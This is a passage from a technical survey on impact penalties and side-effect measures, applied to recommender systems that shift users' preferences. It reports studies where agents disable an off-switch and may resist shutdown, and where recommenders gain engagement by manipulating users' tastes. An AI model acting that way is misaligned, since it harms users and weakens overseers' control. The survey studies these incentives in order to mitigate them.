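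The passes relied on information that the operator of a recommender system may lack. For each penalty in each room, the researchers tried eight values of *β* between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of safe behavior that the agent never saw. A pass means that some value of *β* works, but an operator without such a measure would still have to find it. The agent also had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and nobody has such a model for a user.

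### Counting gains as well as losses

Relative reachability as defined above penalizes only losses, while attainable utility also penalizes gains. To justify penalizing an agent for becoming more capable, Turner and colleagues describe a room where the agent will be shut down unless it disables an off-switch. Once shut down, the agent can't pursue any goals, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can attain. A penalty on losses alone doesn't count this increase, and an agent with that penalty disabled the switch.

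Turner and colleagues' full method uses the stepwise baseline with rollouts and penalizes changes in both directions. It passed all five of their tests, while every variant that changed one of these choices failed at least one. The auxiliary goals were random, and in one room five were enough. They explain that random goals can work because many goals depend on the same things. For example, broken factory equipment makes most jobs harder, probably including the one the designers should have specified.

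Whether the penalty counts only losses or all changes also matters for a feed. In the following invented example, each auxiliary goal is to get clicks on one topic. The attainable click rate is the rate the system could reach by serving that topic well. It differs from the current click rate, since a user may click on no cooking videos only because the feed shows none.

| Topic | Attainable under the baseline | Attainable under the policy | Loss | Absolute change |
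|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Science | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Music | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cooking | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.2 |

Suppose the policy raises engagement by 0.05. A penalty that counts only losses outweighs this gain when *β* is above 0.05 / 0.125 = 0.4, and a penalty that counts all changes outweighs it when *β* is above 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25.

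These thresholds hold when the gain and the penalty recur equally often, as they do with an inaction baseline while the change lasts. With a stepwise baseline, the system is penalized only once for a change that may bring in extra clicks for months. If the whole change happens in one step and *γ* is 0.9, the discounted gains add up to 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5, and the thresholds rise to 4 and 2.5.

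Suppose instead that the policy makes the user more likely to click on everything, so that all four rates rise by 0.2. This could be a sign of overuse. The mean loss is zero, so a penalty on losses would not discourage it, however large *β* is. A penalty on all changes would, because the mean absolute change is 0.2, the same as in the table. But that penalty also discourages welcome discoveries. If the user takes up cooking and only that rate changes, from 0.2 to 0.6, the mean absolute change is 0.1.

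An impact penalty cannot distinguish a discovery from a compulsion, whatever the value of *β*. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues more generally that deviation measures still need some notion of which effects are good, neutral or bad. This weakens the original appeal of impact penalties, which was that designers would not have to make those judgments explicit.

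Designers also make such a judgment when they choose the list of topics. If they split science into physics, chemistry and biology, each of which falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the mean loss for the same user rises from 0.125 to 0.15. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which designers could learn from human feedback. An operator could likewise give more weight to topics that users say they don't want to lose.

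### What a user can still reach

Research on recommenders has its own version of reachability, which is about how much control users have over their feeds. *Recommendations and User Agency* (2019) defines a user's recourse as the percentage of unseen items that the user could get the system to recommend, for instance by changing old ratings or reacting differently to a batch of new items. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (2021) extends this to systems with some randomness. For each user and item, it calculates how high the user could raise the probability that the system recommends the item.

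An operator can compute these numbers without predicting user behavior, because they depend only on the system and what its interface allows. That makes them easier to obtain than attainable click rates. However, the early measure covers only one round of reactions. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) adds versions that measure the user's influence across several steps as the recommendations change.

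Recourse doesn't always match taste. Someone who has lost interest in science may still be only two clicks away from a feed full of it. Their recourse would be high, but their attainable click rate on science would be low. If someone is keenly interested in science but has no way to get it into their feed, the system needs a change to its interface more than a penalty on preference shifts.

### From small rooms to larger ones

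Exact relative reachability requires comparing every state with every other, which is infeasible for a platform. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) scaled up attainable utility by using a single auxiliary goal. They tested it in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die on a large grid. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns, and the side effect is damage to green cells, which the reward ignores. A neural network compressed what the agent saw into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number high.

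The penalty reduced side effects by about 72%, 61%, 37% and 25% in the four tasks, compared with the same learning algorithm without it. The agent earned about as much reward or more in three of the tasks and less in one. With a much heavier penalty, the agent stopped moving.

A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state protected the green cells better in two tasks where little changed on its own. But in the task where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. Recommending content to users is more like that last task, since their lives keep changing whatever the feed shows.

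Turner and colleagues mention recommenders that radicalize their users as an example of a side effect, but they did not test one. A single arbitrary goal may not work as well for recommenders as it does in SafeLife, where they suspect it works because destroying a pattern makes many goals harder at once. When a user moves from news digests to partisan clips, it becomes harder to reach them with digests but easier with clips, so the value of a goal that mixes the two may hardly change. An operator would do better to choose goals for the particular changes it wants to detect.

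### Keeping future tasks possible

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else later. For example, a robot that breaks a vase cannot later put flowers in it. They therefore add a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, each defined by a goal state to reach. A task that would take *N* steps is worth *γ*ᴺ.

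On its own, this reward again gives the agent a reason to interfere, because a future task might involve the sushi. The fix is to imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy so far, and to reward the real agent for a future task only when both agents have completed it. If the task takes five steps from the actual state and ten from the baseline state, the reward is *γ*¹⁰, so the real agent gains nothing by making the task easier. If the customer has already eaten the sushi in the baseline, tasks that need the sushi earn no reward, and the agent has no reason to take it.

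When each action has only one possible outcome, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that it rules out interference. The proof does not cover outcomes that depend on chance, such as users' reactions. In the sushi room, the agent interfered in every episode without the baseline and never with it. Larger rooms require a neural-network approximation, which interfered 0.05 times per episode with the baseline and 0.64 times without it. In the largest room, the approximation still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the reward.

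The same paper reverses the earlier preference for the stepwise baseline. In its example, an agent has to leave a house to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the vase would break if it did nothing more. Closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty, so the agent leaves it open and the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues recommend an inaction baseline from the start of the task, under which the agent can avoid the penalty by closing the door.

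That choice again allows offsetting, such as putting a rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues distinguish undoing a by-product of the work, such as an open door, from undoing its purpose, such as an intact vase. They conclude that no existing baseline lets the agent undo by-products while preventing it from undoing the purpose. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested continuing to reward the agent while the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues reply that this could make the agent resist shutdown, and that many tasks have no point of completion. Running a feed is one such task, because the system is rewarded for each click.

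Both halves of this distinction apply to recommenders. If a recommender fills a user's recommendations with horror films in October and the user's taste narrows as a result, it should help restore the variety. But if the user asked for jazz and now loves it, the recommender should leave that taste alone. The user's click records will look much the same in both cases.

### What it means for a feed to do nothing

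A feed can't do nothing the way a robot can stand still, because it has to show something, even if it is a blank page. An operator can choose the baseline from the same comparison feeds used in an experiment, and the choice determines which changes count as side effects. If the baseline is a blank page, for example, almost any interest the user develops on the platform counts as a side effect.

Researchers disagree about what the baseline should represent. In the paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues want it to be what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent is not responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. Lindner and colleagues want it to be a safe policy, and point out that for an agent driving on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noted a related problem in 2018, which is that an agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee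 if the baseline is a crash that would spill it anyway.

For a feed, a default baseline and a safe baseline can lead to opposite conclusions. Facebook's chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than its ranked one. If an operator uses such a feed as the default baseline, a recommender that leaves users just as misinformed counts as having no side effect, and one that leaves them better informed may be penalized. An operator who wants a safe baseline has to decide which changes in users are acceptable. This is the idea behind safe shifts, which are preference changes that designers are willing to trust.

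The penalty also depends on when the baseline starts. A stepwise baseline replaces the ranking for only one slate, so it keeps every account that the user followed because of earlier rankings. On X, the algorithm's effect persisted through such follows after the algorithm was switched off. An inaction baseline that starts on the day the user joined would let the penalty include that effect, but the operator would have to estimate what the user would be like after years with a different feed.

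Recent theory avoids some of these problems by comparing outcomes instead of states. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define baseline value as how good the outcome would be, according to the designer's own preferences, if nobody deployed the agent. They call anything below that baseline detrimental. By this standard, a welcome discovery would not count against a recommender, however much it changed the user. But the calculation requires the designer's true preferences, so it is useful for analyzing risks, not as a penalty that an operator could simply add to a reward.

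### Penalties that take other people into account

The measures so far concern what the agent itself can still do. In a feed, attainable utility preservation protects the recommender's ability to get clicks on cooking posts, but not the user's ability to get up for work.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead reward the agent for leaving others well placed. When it finishes, it receives its own reward plus an extra term:

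*α*₁*r* + *γα*₂ × (sum over *V* of *P*(*V*) × *V*(final state))

Each *V* is a guess about how well others will do from a given state, and *P*(*V*) is the probability that the guess is right. The "caring coefficients" *α*₁ and *α*₂ weight the agent's own reward and the reward of others, respectively.

In a related test, two agents act at the same time and both need the only key to a factory. With *α*₁ at 1 and *α*₂ close to zero, the first agent keeps the key, scoring −24 while the other scores −123. Once *α*₂ exceeds about 0.011, the first agent takes one extra step to return the key, and the scores become −25 and −33. When *α*₂ exceeds 1, it lets the other agent go first. A tiny *α*₂ is enough to change the first agent's behavior when a small sacrifice prevents a large loss. Pausing autoplay at two in the morning might be such a case, if the platform loses a few views and the user gains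 hours of sleep.

One variant caps each *V* at its value in the starting state, so it counts harm to others but not help. The agent could still harm some people and make up for it elsewhere. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to realistically guess what others value.

The method also assumes that the other agents' behavior is fixed, which is a problem for recommenders because users' values can change. A user who has moved from digests to partisan clips may be worse off by their old values but better off by their new ones. If the system learns *V* from recent behavior, it can increase its reward by making users easier to please.

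Leaving people as they are can also be the wrong aim. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, put an agent in a room with a person trapped in a large vat, which the agent could smash to free them. In one layout, an agent with only a side-effect penalty left almost every vat intact and rescued the person 0.3% of the time. An agent with only an empathy term always rescued the person, but it also smashed nearly every vat in a similar room where nobody was trapped. An agent with both rescued the person 99.8% of the time and spared 99% of the empty vats.

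A penalty on preference shifts could likewise discourage a recommender from steering someone who watches video after video about self-harm towards other material, because that would be a large change from the starting state. The empathy term would not transfer easily to a feed. The simulated agent learned that vats are bad by getting stuck in them itself during training, but a recommender doesn't experience the harms its users do, such as lost sleep.

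### Side effects on what people believe

A recommender can also change what people believe without changing their tastes. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines such effects as changes to the knowledge or beliefs of others that the objective does not explicitly specify. For example, a robot that moves someone's keys may leave the owner wrong or unsure about where they are. Learning something true can also do harm, such as when it spoils a surprise party or reveals private information.

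The considerate reward can be adapted to people who cannot see everything by making the value of a state depend on what the person has observed as well as on the state itself. In a simulated kitchen, a robot took utensils and dishes from two cupboards to cook a meal, and a person later came looking for one or the other. An ordinary robot put everything in the nearest cupboard. A robot that assumed the person could see everything put it all in the cupboard that would have been most convenient for someone who knew where the items were. Only the robot that accounted for the person's beliefs put each item back where the person expected it.

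In another test, the shortest path ran over a "wet floor" sign. The other two agents knocked it over, and the person slipped. The floor was equally wet either way, so a measure of physical damage to the floor would have missed the harm.

A feed can also give users false beliefs. If it stops showing a friend's posts, the user may conclude that the friend has stopped posting. If it shows every burglary within fifty miles, the user may think crime is rising when it isn't. Neither belief necessarily changes which topics the user clicks on, so the four-topic penalty could be zero in both cases.

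The kitchen method would miss some of these errors because it penalizes a false belief only if the belief leads the person to do worse at their task. It also relies on a set of possible human strategies that Klassen and colleagues wrote by hand. They propose modeling beliefs explicitly, which would allow a direct penalty for false ones. Penalizing every change of belief would be a mistake, because a feed should update its users' beliefs when the world changes, such as when a storm closes the roads.

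## Predicting preference shifts before release and penalizing them

To penalize a recommender for changing its users, an operator has to estimate how their preferences would develop under that recommender and under some alternative. Neither is directly observable. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating both from records that platforms already keep. Their procedure has four steps:

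1. Learn a model of users from the slates they saw in the past and the items they chose.
2. Simulate how those users' preferences would develop under a new policy.
3. Compare the simulated preferences with safe shifts, the changes that designers trust.
4. Train the new policy with a penalty based on that comparison.

An operator could also stop after the third step and use the comparison to choose between candidate systems.

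### Learning hidden preferences from choices

Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a hidden vector *u*ₜ and each item as a vector *x*. The engagement value of an item is *x*·*u*ₜ, the sum of the products of matching entries. In their experiments every vector has length 1, so the value ranges from −1 for an item directly opposed to the user's taste to 1 for a perfect match.

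To work back from choices to preferences, they assume that they already know how preferences lead to choices. They use the conditional logit model, a standard formula in economics:

chance of choosing *x* ∝ (share of *x* in the slate) × e^(*b* × *x*·*u*ₜ)

The number *b* sets how predictably users follow their preferences. Suppose a slate is half politics and half cooking, and a user values politics at 1 and cooking at 0. The user picks politics 73% of the time if *b* is 1 and 98% of the time if *b* is 4.

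A neural network takes in the slates and choices so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice formula converts this distribution into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit what users chose, so the training data don't have to include preferences.

To forecast how a new policy would affect a user's preferences, the operator simulates their interactions. At each step, the policy picks a slate of items, and the operator draws a choice from the predicted distribution of the user's choices, then adds the slate and the choice to the user's history. Averaging many such runs gives the expected preferences at each future step.

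A forecast that starts from a user's current preferences doesn't measure changes that earlier recommendations have already caused. The experiments that switched off X's algorithm for existing users had the same limitation. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and a third to estimate how those preferences would have developed if a different policy had been used from the start. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than the forward forecasts.

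### Which changes to trust

Carroll and colleagues try two definitions of a safe shift. One treats any departure from the user's initial preferences *u*₀ as suspect. They call this definition "very crude", and like any starting-state baseline, it also penalizes ordinary changes of mind.

The other is what Carroll and colleagues call natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the ways users' preferences would change if they could see and digest everything on the platform. No user can do that, so they instead use the preferences that users would develop under a recommender that picks slates at random. I write these preferences as *n*ₜ below.

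For either safe shift, with *w*ₜ standing for the safe preferences, they define the distance as

*D* = sum over *t* of the expected value of (*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*w*ₜ)

where *x*ₜ is the item that the user chose under the new policy. *D* is low if those items would also have appealed to the person the user would otherwise have been.

*D* can be negative, and it can be zero even when preferences have changed, so it is not a distance in the mathematical sense. Suppose a user's taste has turned by 60 degrees from its safe direction. An item that matches the new taste has a value of 1 under the new preferences and 0.5 under the safe ones, so it adds 0.5 to *D*. An item that matches the old taste adds −0.5, and one halfway between the two adds nothing. The user has changed by the same amount in all three cases. A recommender can therefore lower *D* without reversing the change, by showing people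 things they no longer want. An operator who wants to know how far users have moved should also report the angle between *u*ₜ and *w*ₜ.

### Turning the comparison into a penalty

The penalized objective subtracts both distances from total engagement, with weights *ν*₁ and *ν*₂:

(sum over *t* of the expected value of *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ) − *ν*₁*D*(initial) − *ν*₂*D*(natural)

Substituting the definition of *D* gives, for each step,

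(1 − *ν*₁ − *ν*₂) *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ + *ν*₁ *x*ₜ·*u*₀ + *ν*₂ *x*ₜ·*n*ₜ

With the penalty, the system optimizes a weighted sum of the preferences of three versions of the user: the current one, the original one and the one who would have had a random feed. Carroll and colleagues weight the three equally by setting *ν*₁ and *ν*₂ to 1/3. If *ν*₁ and *ν*₂ add up to more than 1, the current user's preferences get a negative weight, and the system is rewarded for showing people things they dislike.

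The pseudocode in the paper's appendix adds *D* to the reward instead of subtracting it. This would encourage preference shifts, so an engineer should follow the formula.

### A test on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues needed to know users' true preferences to check their estimates, so they simulated the users too. Tastes and items are directions on a circle. Users start with tastes around 130 degrees and drift towards tastes that they expect future slates to satisfy. They expect those slates to resemble the latest one. Their choices are most predictable near 80 degrees, where *b* peaks at 1, and near 270 degrees, where it peaks at 4. Predictable users bring in more engagement, so a recommender can increase engagement by moving them to 270 degrees. In their conference slides, Carroll and colleagues illustrate such a scale by labelling its ends "sensationalized news" and "dry journalism".

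The dataset contained 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, with 7,500 used to train the user model and 2,500 to check it. But for the main results, Carroll and colleagues trained and scored the recommenders directly on the true simulated users, so that errors in the learned model would not affect the comparison. The scores are totals per trajectory, averaged over 1,000 trajectories. The last two rows are differences between the other rows.

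| | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long-horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement (current preferences) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value under random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |
| *D* from initial preferences | 3.72 | 7.57 | 2.59 | −0.93 |
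| *D* from random-feed preferences | 3.70 | 8.58 | 3.10 | 0.71 |

With random slates, users' preferences tended to drift towards 80 degrees. Long-horizon training without a penalty drove them to the opposite region. It got the most engagement, but the items its users chose would have had slightly negative value under their initial preferences. The unpenalized myopic system moved preferences in the same direction, but less far.

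In long-horizon training, the penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the penalty's effect on engagement as slight, but few companies would say that of a 30% drop. For a platform that currently runs a myopic system, the relevant drop is from 5.71 to 5.28, or about 8%.

The myopic system did better on all three measures with the penalty than without it, and its engagement was 9% higher. But operators shouldn't count on this improvement. Carroll and colleagues call the penalized system's behavior "somewhat arbitrary" because it optimizes the penalized objective only one step ahead.

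The value of −0.93 means that users of the penalized long-horizon system chose items that suited their initial preferences better than their current ones, not that the system left its users unchanged.

The summed metric also favors the penalized systems, because with equal weights it is three times the objective they were trained to maximize, apart from a slight discount on later steps. The high score of 16.05 therefore shows that the training worked, but not that users were better off. The plots of users' preferences are more independent evidence, and they show that the penalized long-horizon system kept users closer to both safe shifts. A stricter test would train the system with one safe shift and score it with the other.

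The ranking does not depend heavily on the equal weights. Suppose the two safe-shift rows each count *k* times as much as engagement. Among these four systems, unpenalized long-horizon training comes first only if *k* is below about 0.16. Penalized long-horizon training comes first once *k* exceeds about 0.23, so an operator who gives users' other selves even a quarter of the weight of their current selves would choose it.

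### Errors in the learned model

A real operator doesn't have the true users. It has to train the recommender in the learned user model, and estimate the scores with that model as well. Carroll and colleagues tested both for long-horizon systems:

| Recommender | True engagement | Estimated engagement | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true users, no penalty | 7.49 | 5.58 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
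| Trained on true users, penalty | 5.28 | 5.42 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained in the learned model, no penalty | 6.40 | 6.49 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained in the learned model, penalty | 5.48 | 5.78 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Training in the learned model worked almost as well as training on the true users, with a true sum of 15.52 against 16.05. The estimates ranked both penalized systems above both unpenalized ones but put the two penalized systems in the wrong order, although Carroll and colleagues say the relative ordering stayed the same.

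The estimated sizes were much less reliable. For the first system in the table, the true *D* from random-feed preferences was 8.58, but the model's estimate was 3.53. An operator who had decided to block any system with a *D* above 5 would have released it. For the systems trained on true users, the model also estimated that the penalty reduced engagement by 3%, when the actual reduction was about 30%. Estimates like these can help operators choose between very different systems, but they are a poor basis for a fixed safety threshold.

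The estimates would probably be worse with real data. In the simulated dataset, no slate depended on what the user had chosen before, and about 40% of slates were the same as those the random recommender would show. A real music service plays jazz to people it expects to like jazz, so its operator can't tell from the logs whether the recommendations created the taste. An operator therefore needs some randomly chosen recommendations in its data, preferably from several policies.

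### What a choice reveals

The procedure also depends on the choice formula. Suppose a user who picked politics over cooking 73% of the time now picks it 98% of the time. This could mean that the gap between the user's values for the two subjects has grown from 1 to 4 while *b* stayed at 1, or that the gap is unchanged and the user has only become more consistent, with *b* rising from 1 to 4. In the simulation, the estimator had the correct value of *b* for every taste.

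Carroll and colleagues repeated the preference estimates with wrong values of *b*. The estimates stayed accurate under a moderate error but became less accurate under a larger one. Choices also became harder to predict as the formula got further from the truth, so an operator could compare formulas by how well they predict choices outside the training data. But different preferences can sometimes produce identical choices, and then more data of the same kind won't separate them. Switching formulas can also change the conclusions. Barlacchi and colleagues cite work in which predictions about diversity changed significantly when researchers replaced a logit model with one of bounded rationality.

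Self-control is a harder problem, because the formula treats someone who overrides their own time limit as someone who simply likes the videos. Carroll and colleagues concede that their "preferences" only describe behavior in the moment. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A preference vector inferred from clicks mostly captures short-term wants. If a feed strengthens a want at the expense of a goal, *D* may register the stronger want, but it has no term for the neglected goal.

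The simulated users also have to pick something from every slate, so they can never close the app. This rules out studying overuse or users who leave because they are unhappy. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding an option to choose nothing.

### Is a random feed natural?

A random feed removes the recommender's selection but still draws on the catalogue, and creators may have made much of that material to suit earlier versions of the algorithm. In Kalra's experiment in India, random posts increased exposure to toxic content among the users who had previously seen the least of it. If those users developed a taste for such posts, the procedure would classify the change as a natural shift.

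A later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), examines what happens when a system judges its actions by preferences other than the user's current ones. Judging by initial preferences can lock people into those preferences. In one example, Bob wants no conspiracy content unless he becomes a conspiracy theorist, in which case he always wants it. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it has an incentive to keep him one, and to turn him back into one if he changes his mind.

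Judging by natural shifts avoids this if Bob would have changed his mind anyway. But neither safe shift guarantees that the system will leave people alone. In another example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. Without the system, he would keep the ambition but never pursue it. A system that serves either his initial or his natural preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, because he wants to be a poet under both. Two of the three terms in the 2022 objective would reward this.

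In the 2024 paper, Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider two stricter rules. The first forbids any policy that changes how preferences develop compared with inaction. The second accepts a policy only if no version of the person would rate it worse than inaction. Under both rules, inaction is often the only acceptable policy. The researchers compare eight objectives in all and find that each one either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. To decide which preference shifts are safe, an operator therefore has to judge which influence is legitimate, and collecting more data can't settle that.

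### From assumed users to real viewing data

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) divides research on changing preferences into work that takes a model of change from existing literature and work that learns one from data, as Carroll and colleagues do. The first approach is still common. For example, *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) looks for policies that reduce harm when users' preferences change, but assumes both a formula for how users choose and a form for how their preferences change.

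The closest counterpart with real data is *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), which fits a model to 35 days of viewing by about two million American Netflix users. Like Carroll and colleagues' model, the model infers a taste vector from each user's history and feeds it into a logit formula. It also includes the option of watching nothing and a bonus for titles that Netflix displays prominently. The bonus separates the effect of a recommendation from the user's own taste, and the paper estimates it from the random variation that Netflix builds into its recommendations.

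They then checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, Netflix showed each group more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from outside it. The researchers measured where viewing went when some titles became less prominent, including how much was lost. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured results and explained 73% of the variation.

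This is much better evidence than a simulation can provide, but the experiment tested only whether the model predicts what people watch when the display changes, not whether it predicts lasting changes in taste. The model also gives a title the same bonus for every user, so it can't identify people who are unusually easy to influence. Zielnicki and colleagues avoid claims about how much users benefit.

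Such a model could still help estimate a safe shift without giving millions of people a bad feed. Zielnicki and colleagues simulated a random recommender and found that engagement would fall by 16%. They think the real loss would be larger, because users would stop trusting the recommendations. A small platform might struggle to copy the method, because the model's fit to the experiment was nearly 60% worse with data from only 1% of users.

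### Language models as simulated users

Operators can also ask a language model to play the user, but early results were weak. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) tested models on 31,865 real shopping sessions. Prompted models predicted 11.86% of people's actions correctly, and a model trained further on such sessions reached 17.26%. On a different shopping dataset, *AlignUSER* (2026) reports 53% for its best simulator and 22% for GPT-4.1.

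In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether simulators can predict what a new recommender will do, which is a different task from predicting the next click. They took two ranking policies that a large Asian shopping platform had compared in a real experiment, ran both on 10,000 simulated users, and measured how much of the real difference in click-through rate each simulator reproduced. Their own simulator, trained on real sessions from the platform, reproduced 71%. Two general-purpose GPT-6 models overestimated the difference, at 158% and 215% of its real size. The other five simulators reproduced between 0.4% and 30%.

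A simulator's accuracy on single actions was a poor indicator of how well it reproduced the real effect. The simulator Customer-R1 predicted 31% of next actions, close to the best simulator's 32%, but reproduced only 19% of the real effect. An operator should therefore choose a simulator by how well it reproduces past experiments. This test alone is weak evidence for that choice, though, because it compared only one pair of policies and covered clicks, not preferences.

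*AlignUSER* used more experiments, 55 from a food recommendation platform, and found a rank correlation between its simulated results and the real ones. Rank correlation doesn't measure whether the effects are the right size. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, the same method, running on a small language model, reproduced only 2% of the real difference. A correct ranking may be enough to choose between two candidate systems, but a penalty also requires an accurate effect size because the system weighs the penalty against engagement.

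Language models may do worse at simulating preference shifts than clicks. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tracked interests over three months and measured an average drift rate of 0.63 for real users, compared with 0.17 for users in a synthetic dataset. The synthetic users also changed more abruptly. That dataset was built to test long-term memory, not recommenders, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. But if simulated users' tastes hardly change, penalizing predicted shifts will have little effect.

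The instructions given to a simulated user can also distort its tastes. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that a trait meant to control only how long the user browses also affected what the user seemed to like, which distorted satisfaction scores. Simulators often leave out relevant factors, too. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) criticizes earlier simulators for largely ignoring differences in addictive behavior, and *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) criticizes them for ignoring the user's situation. For example, a simulator that ignores the time of day won't reveal much about lost sleep.

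Developers of these simulators often acknowledge their limits. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026) compared 500 people with 500 simulated users on the same interface, and warns that the results don't establish whether the simulator can predict satisfaction or rank recommenders in a live test. *AlignUSER* notes that its sessions last a few dozen steps and that simulating social media feeds may need additional components, such as persistent memory.

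Operators may already be able to test more directly whether a simulator predicts changes in taste. When an ordinary experiment comparing two policies ends, the operator can show both groups the same slates for a few days. Because the groups were alike at the start, any consistent difference in what they choose is an after-effect of the policies. The operator can then give the simulator only the two policies and the users' histories from before the experiment, and check whether it predicts that difference.

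## Removing the incentive to change users

A penalty protects users only if it outweighs what the system gains by changing them, so the operator has to estimate both. The alternative is to train the system so that it gains nothing by changing users. Such a system may still change them by accident, and it has no incentive to keep them as they are. Krueger and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a system should not prevent people from changing their minds after hearing a good argument.

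### Shortening the horizon

The simplest method is myopic training (*γ* = 0). In the first toy example, this was enough to keep the system showing the news digest instead of the partisan clip.

In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues explain why a shorter horizon often helps. A system with a shorter horizon has less reason to accept an early loss for a later gain, and it can't learn a strategy that takes more steps than it plans for. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy content, the first post gives the system a reward of −100, and each later one gives it 100 because Bob has become a conspiracy theorist. The strategy is worthwhile only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in simple cases where a user can change only once and permanently, a long enough horizon makes changing the user worthwhile if the changed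 user brings in more reward per step on average.

However, a system with a short horizon ignores long-term harm. A clickbait headline gets more clicks today, but disappointed readers trust the recommendations less later. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a myopic system shows clickbait every time, while a system that plans further ahead avoids it. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

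An operator can also undo myopic training without noticing, by choosing between myopic models based on their results over a month. Krueger and colleagues designed context swapping to address this problem.

### Moving systems between groups of users

Suppose a platform trains ten recommenders on ten separate groups of users. After each step, every recommender moves to the next group. If one recommender makes its users partisan, the next one to serve them gets the extra clicks. The operator keeps the recommenders with the best relative scores, so a recommender that changes its users raises a competitor's score. If there are more recommenders than steps between selection rounds, none of them returns to a group it has already served before the next selection.

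In the prisoner's dilemma test, where a myopic learner should defect, context swapping kept Q-learning from ever settling on cooperation. It also made learners under population-based training cooperate much less, but they still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were only ten learners and selection happened after every step.

Context swapping did not fix the simulated news recommender. Krueger and colleagues think it is poorly suited to that setting because the groups' tastes drift apart, and the best recommendations for one group may not suit the next. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, add that each recommender eventually returns to groups it has served before, so the rotation weakens the incentive without removing it. The method also assumes that the groups don't influence each other. On a social network, users share posts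 with friends in other groups, so one recommender would influence users served by another.

### Freezing the model of the user

In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues suggested rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions, instead of the clicks that users make. The system is still rewarded for finding posts that suit the user, but a change in the user's opinions no longer affects its reward. Everitt and colleagues recommend the same design.

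In the example with the digest and the clip, the frozen model would treat the user's taste as broad throughout. At *γ* = 0.9, showing the clip forever is then worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3, and showing the digest forever is worth 5. The digest is worth more at every horizon, so the operator doesn't have to make the system myopic.

This works only if the predictions describe the original user. A model trained on ordinary logs may overrate clips for users of broad taste, because many of the people who clicked on clips had already become partisan. To avoid this, Carey and colleagues suggest training the model on data in which each user saw only one post, or using a model that assumes posts don't affect each other.

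They also warn that other variables can act as proxies for the one the designer wants to protect. For instance, an operator might reward the system for actual return visits as well as predicted clicks. If partisan users visit more often, the system again gains by making users partisan, even though their changed opinions don't affect the predicted clicks.

A frozen model also goes out of date. The operator can retrain it, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this may not help users whose tastes the system has locked in, because they will express the same tastes at the next retraining. Retraining can also restore the incentive to change users. If the system plans past the next retraining, it can gain by changing the tastes that the new model will learn.

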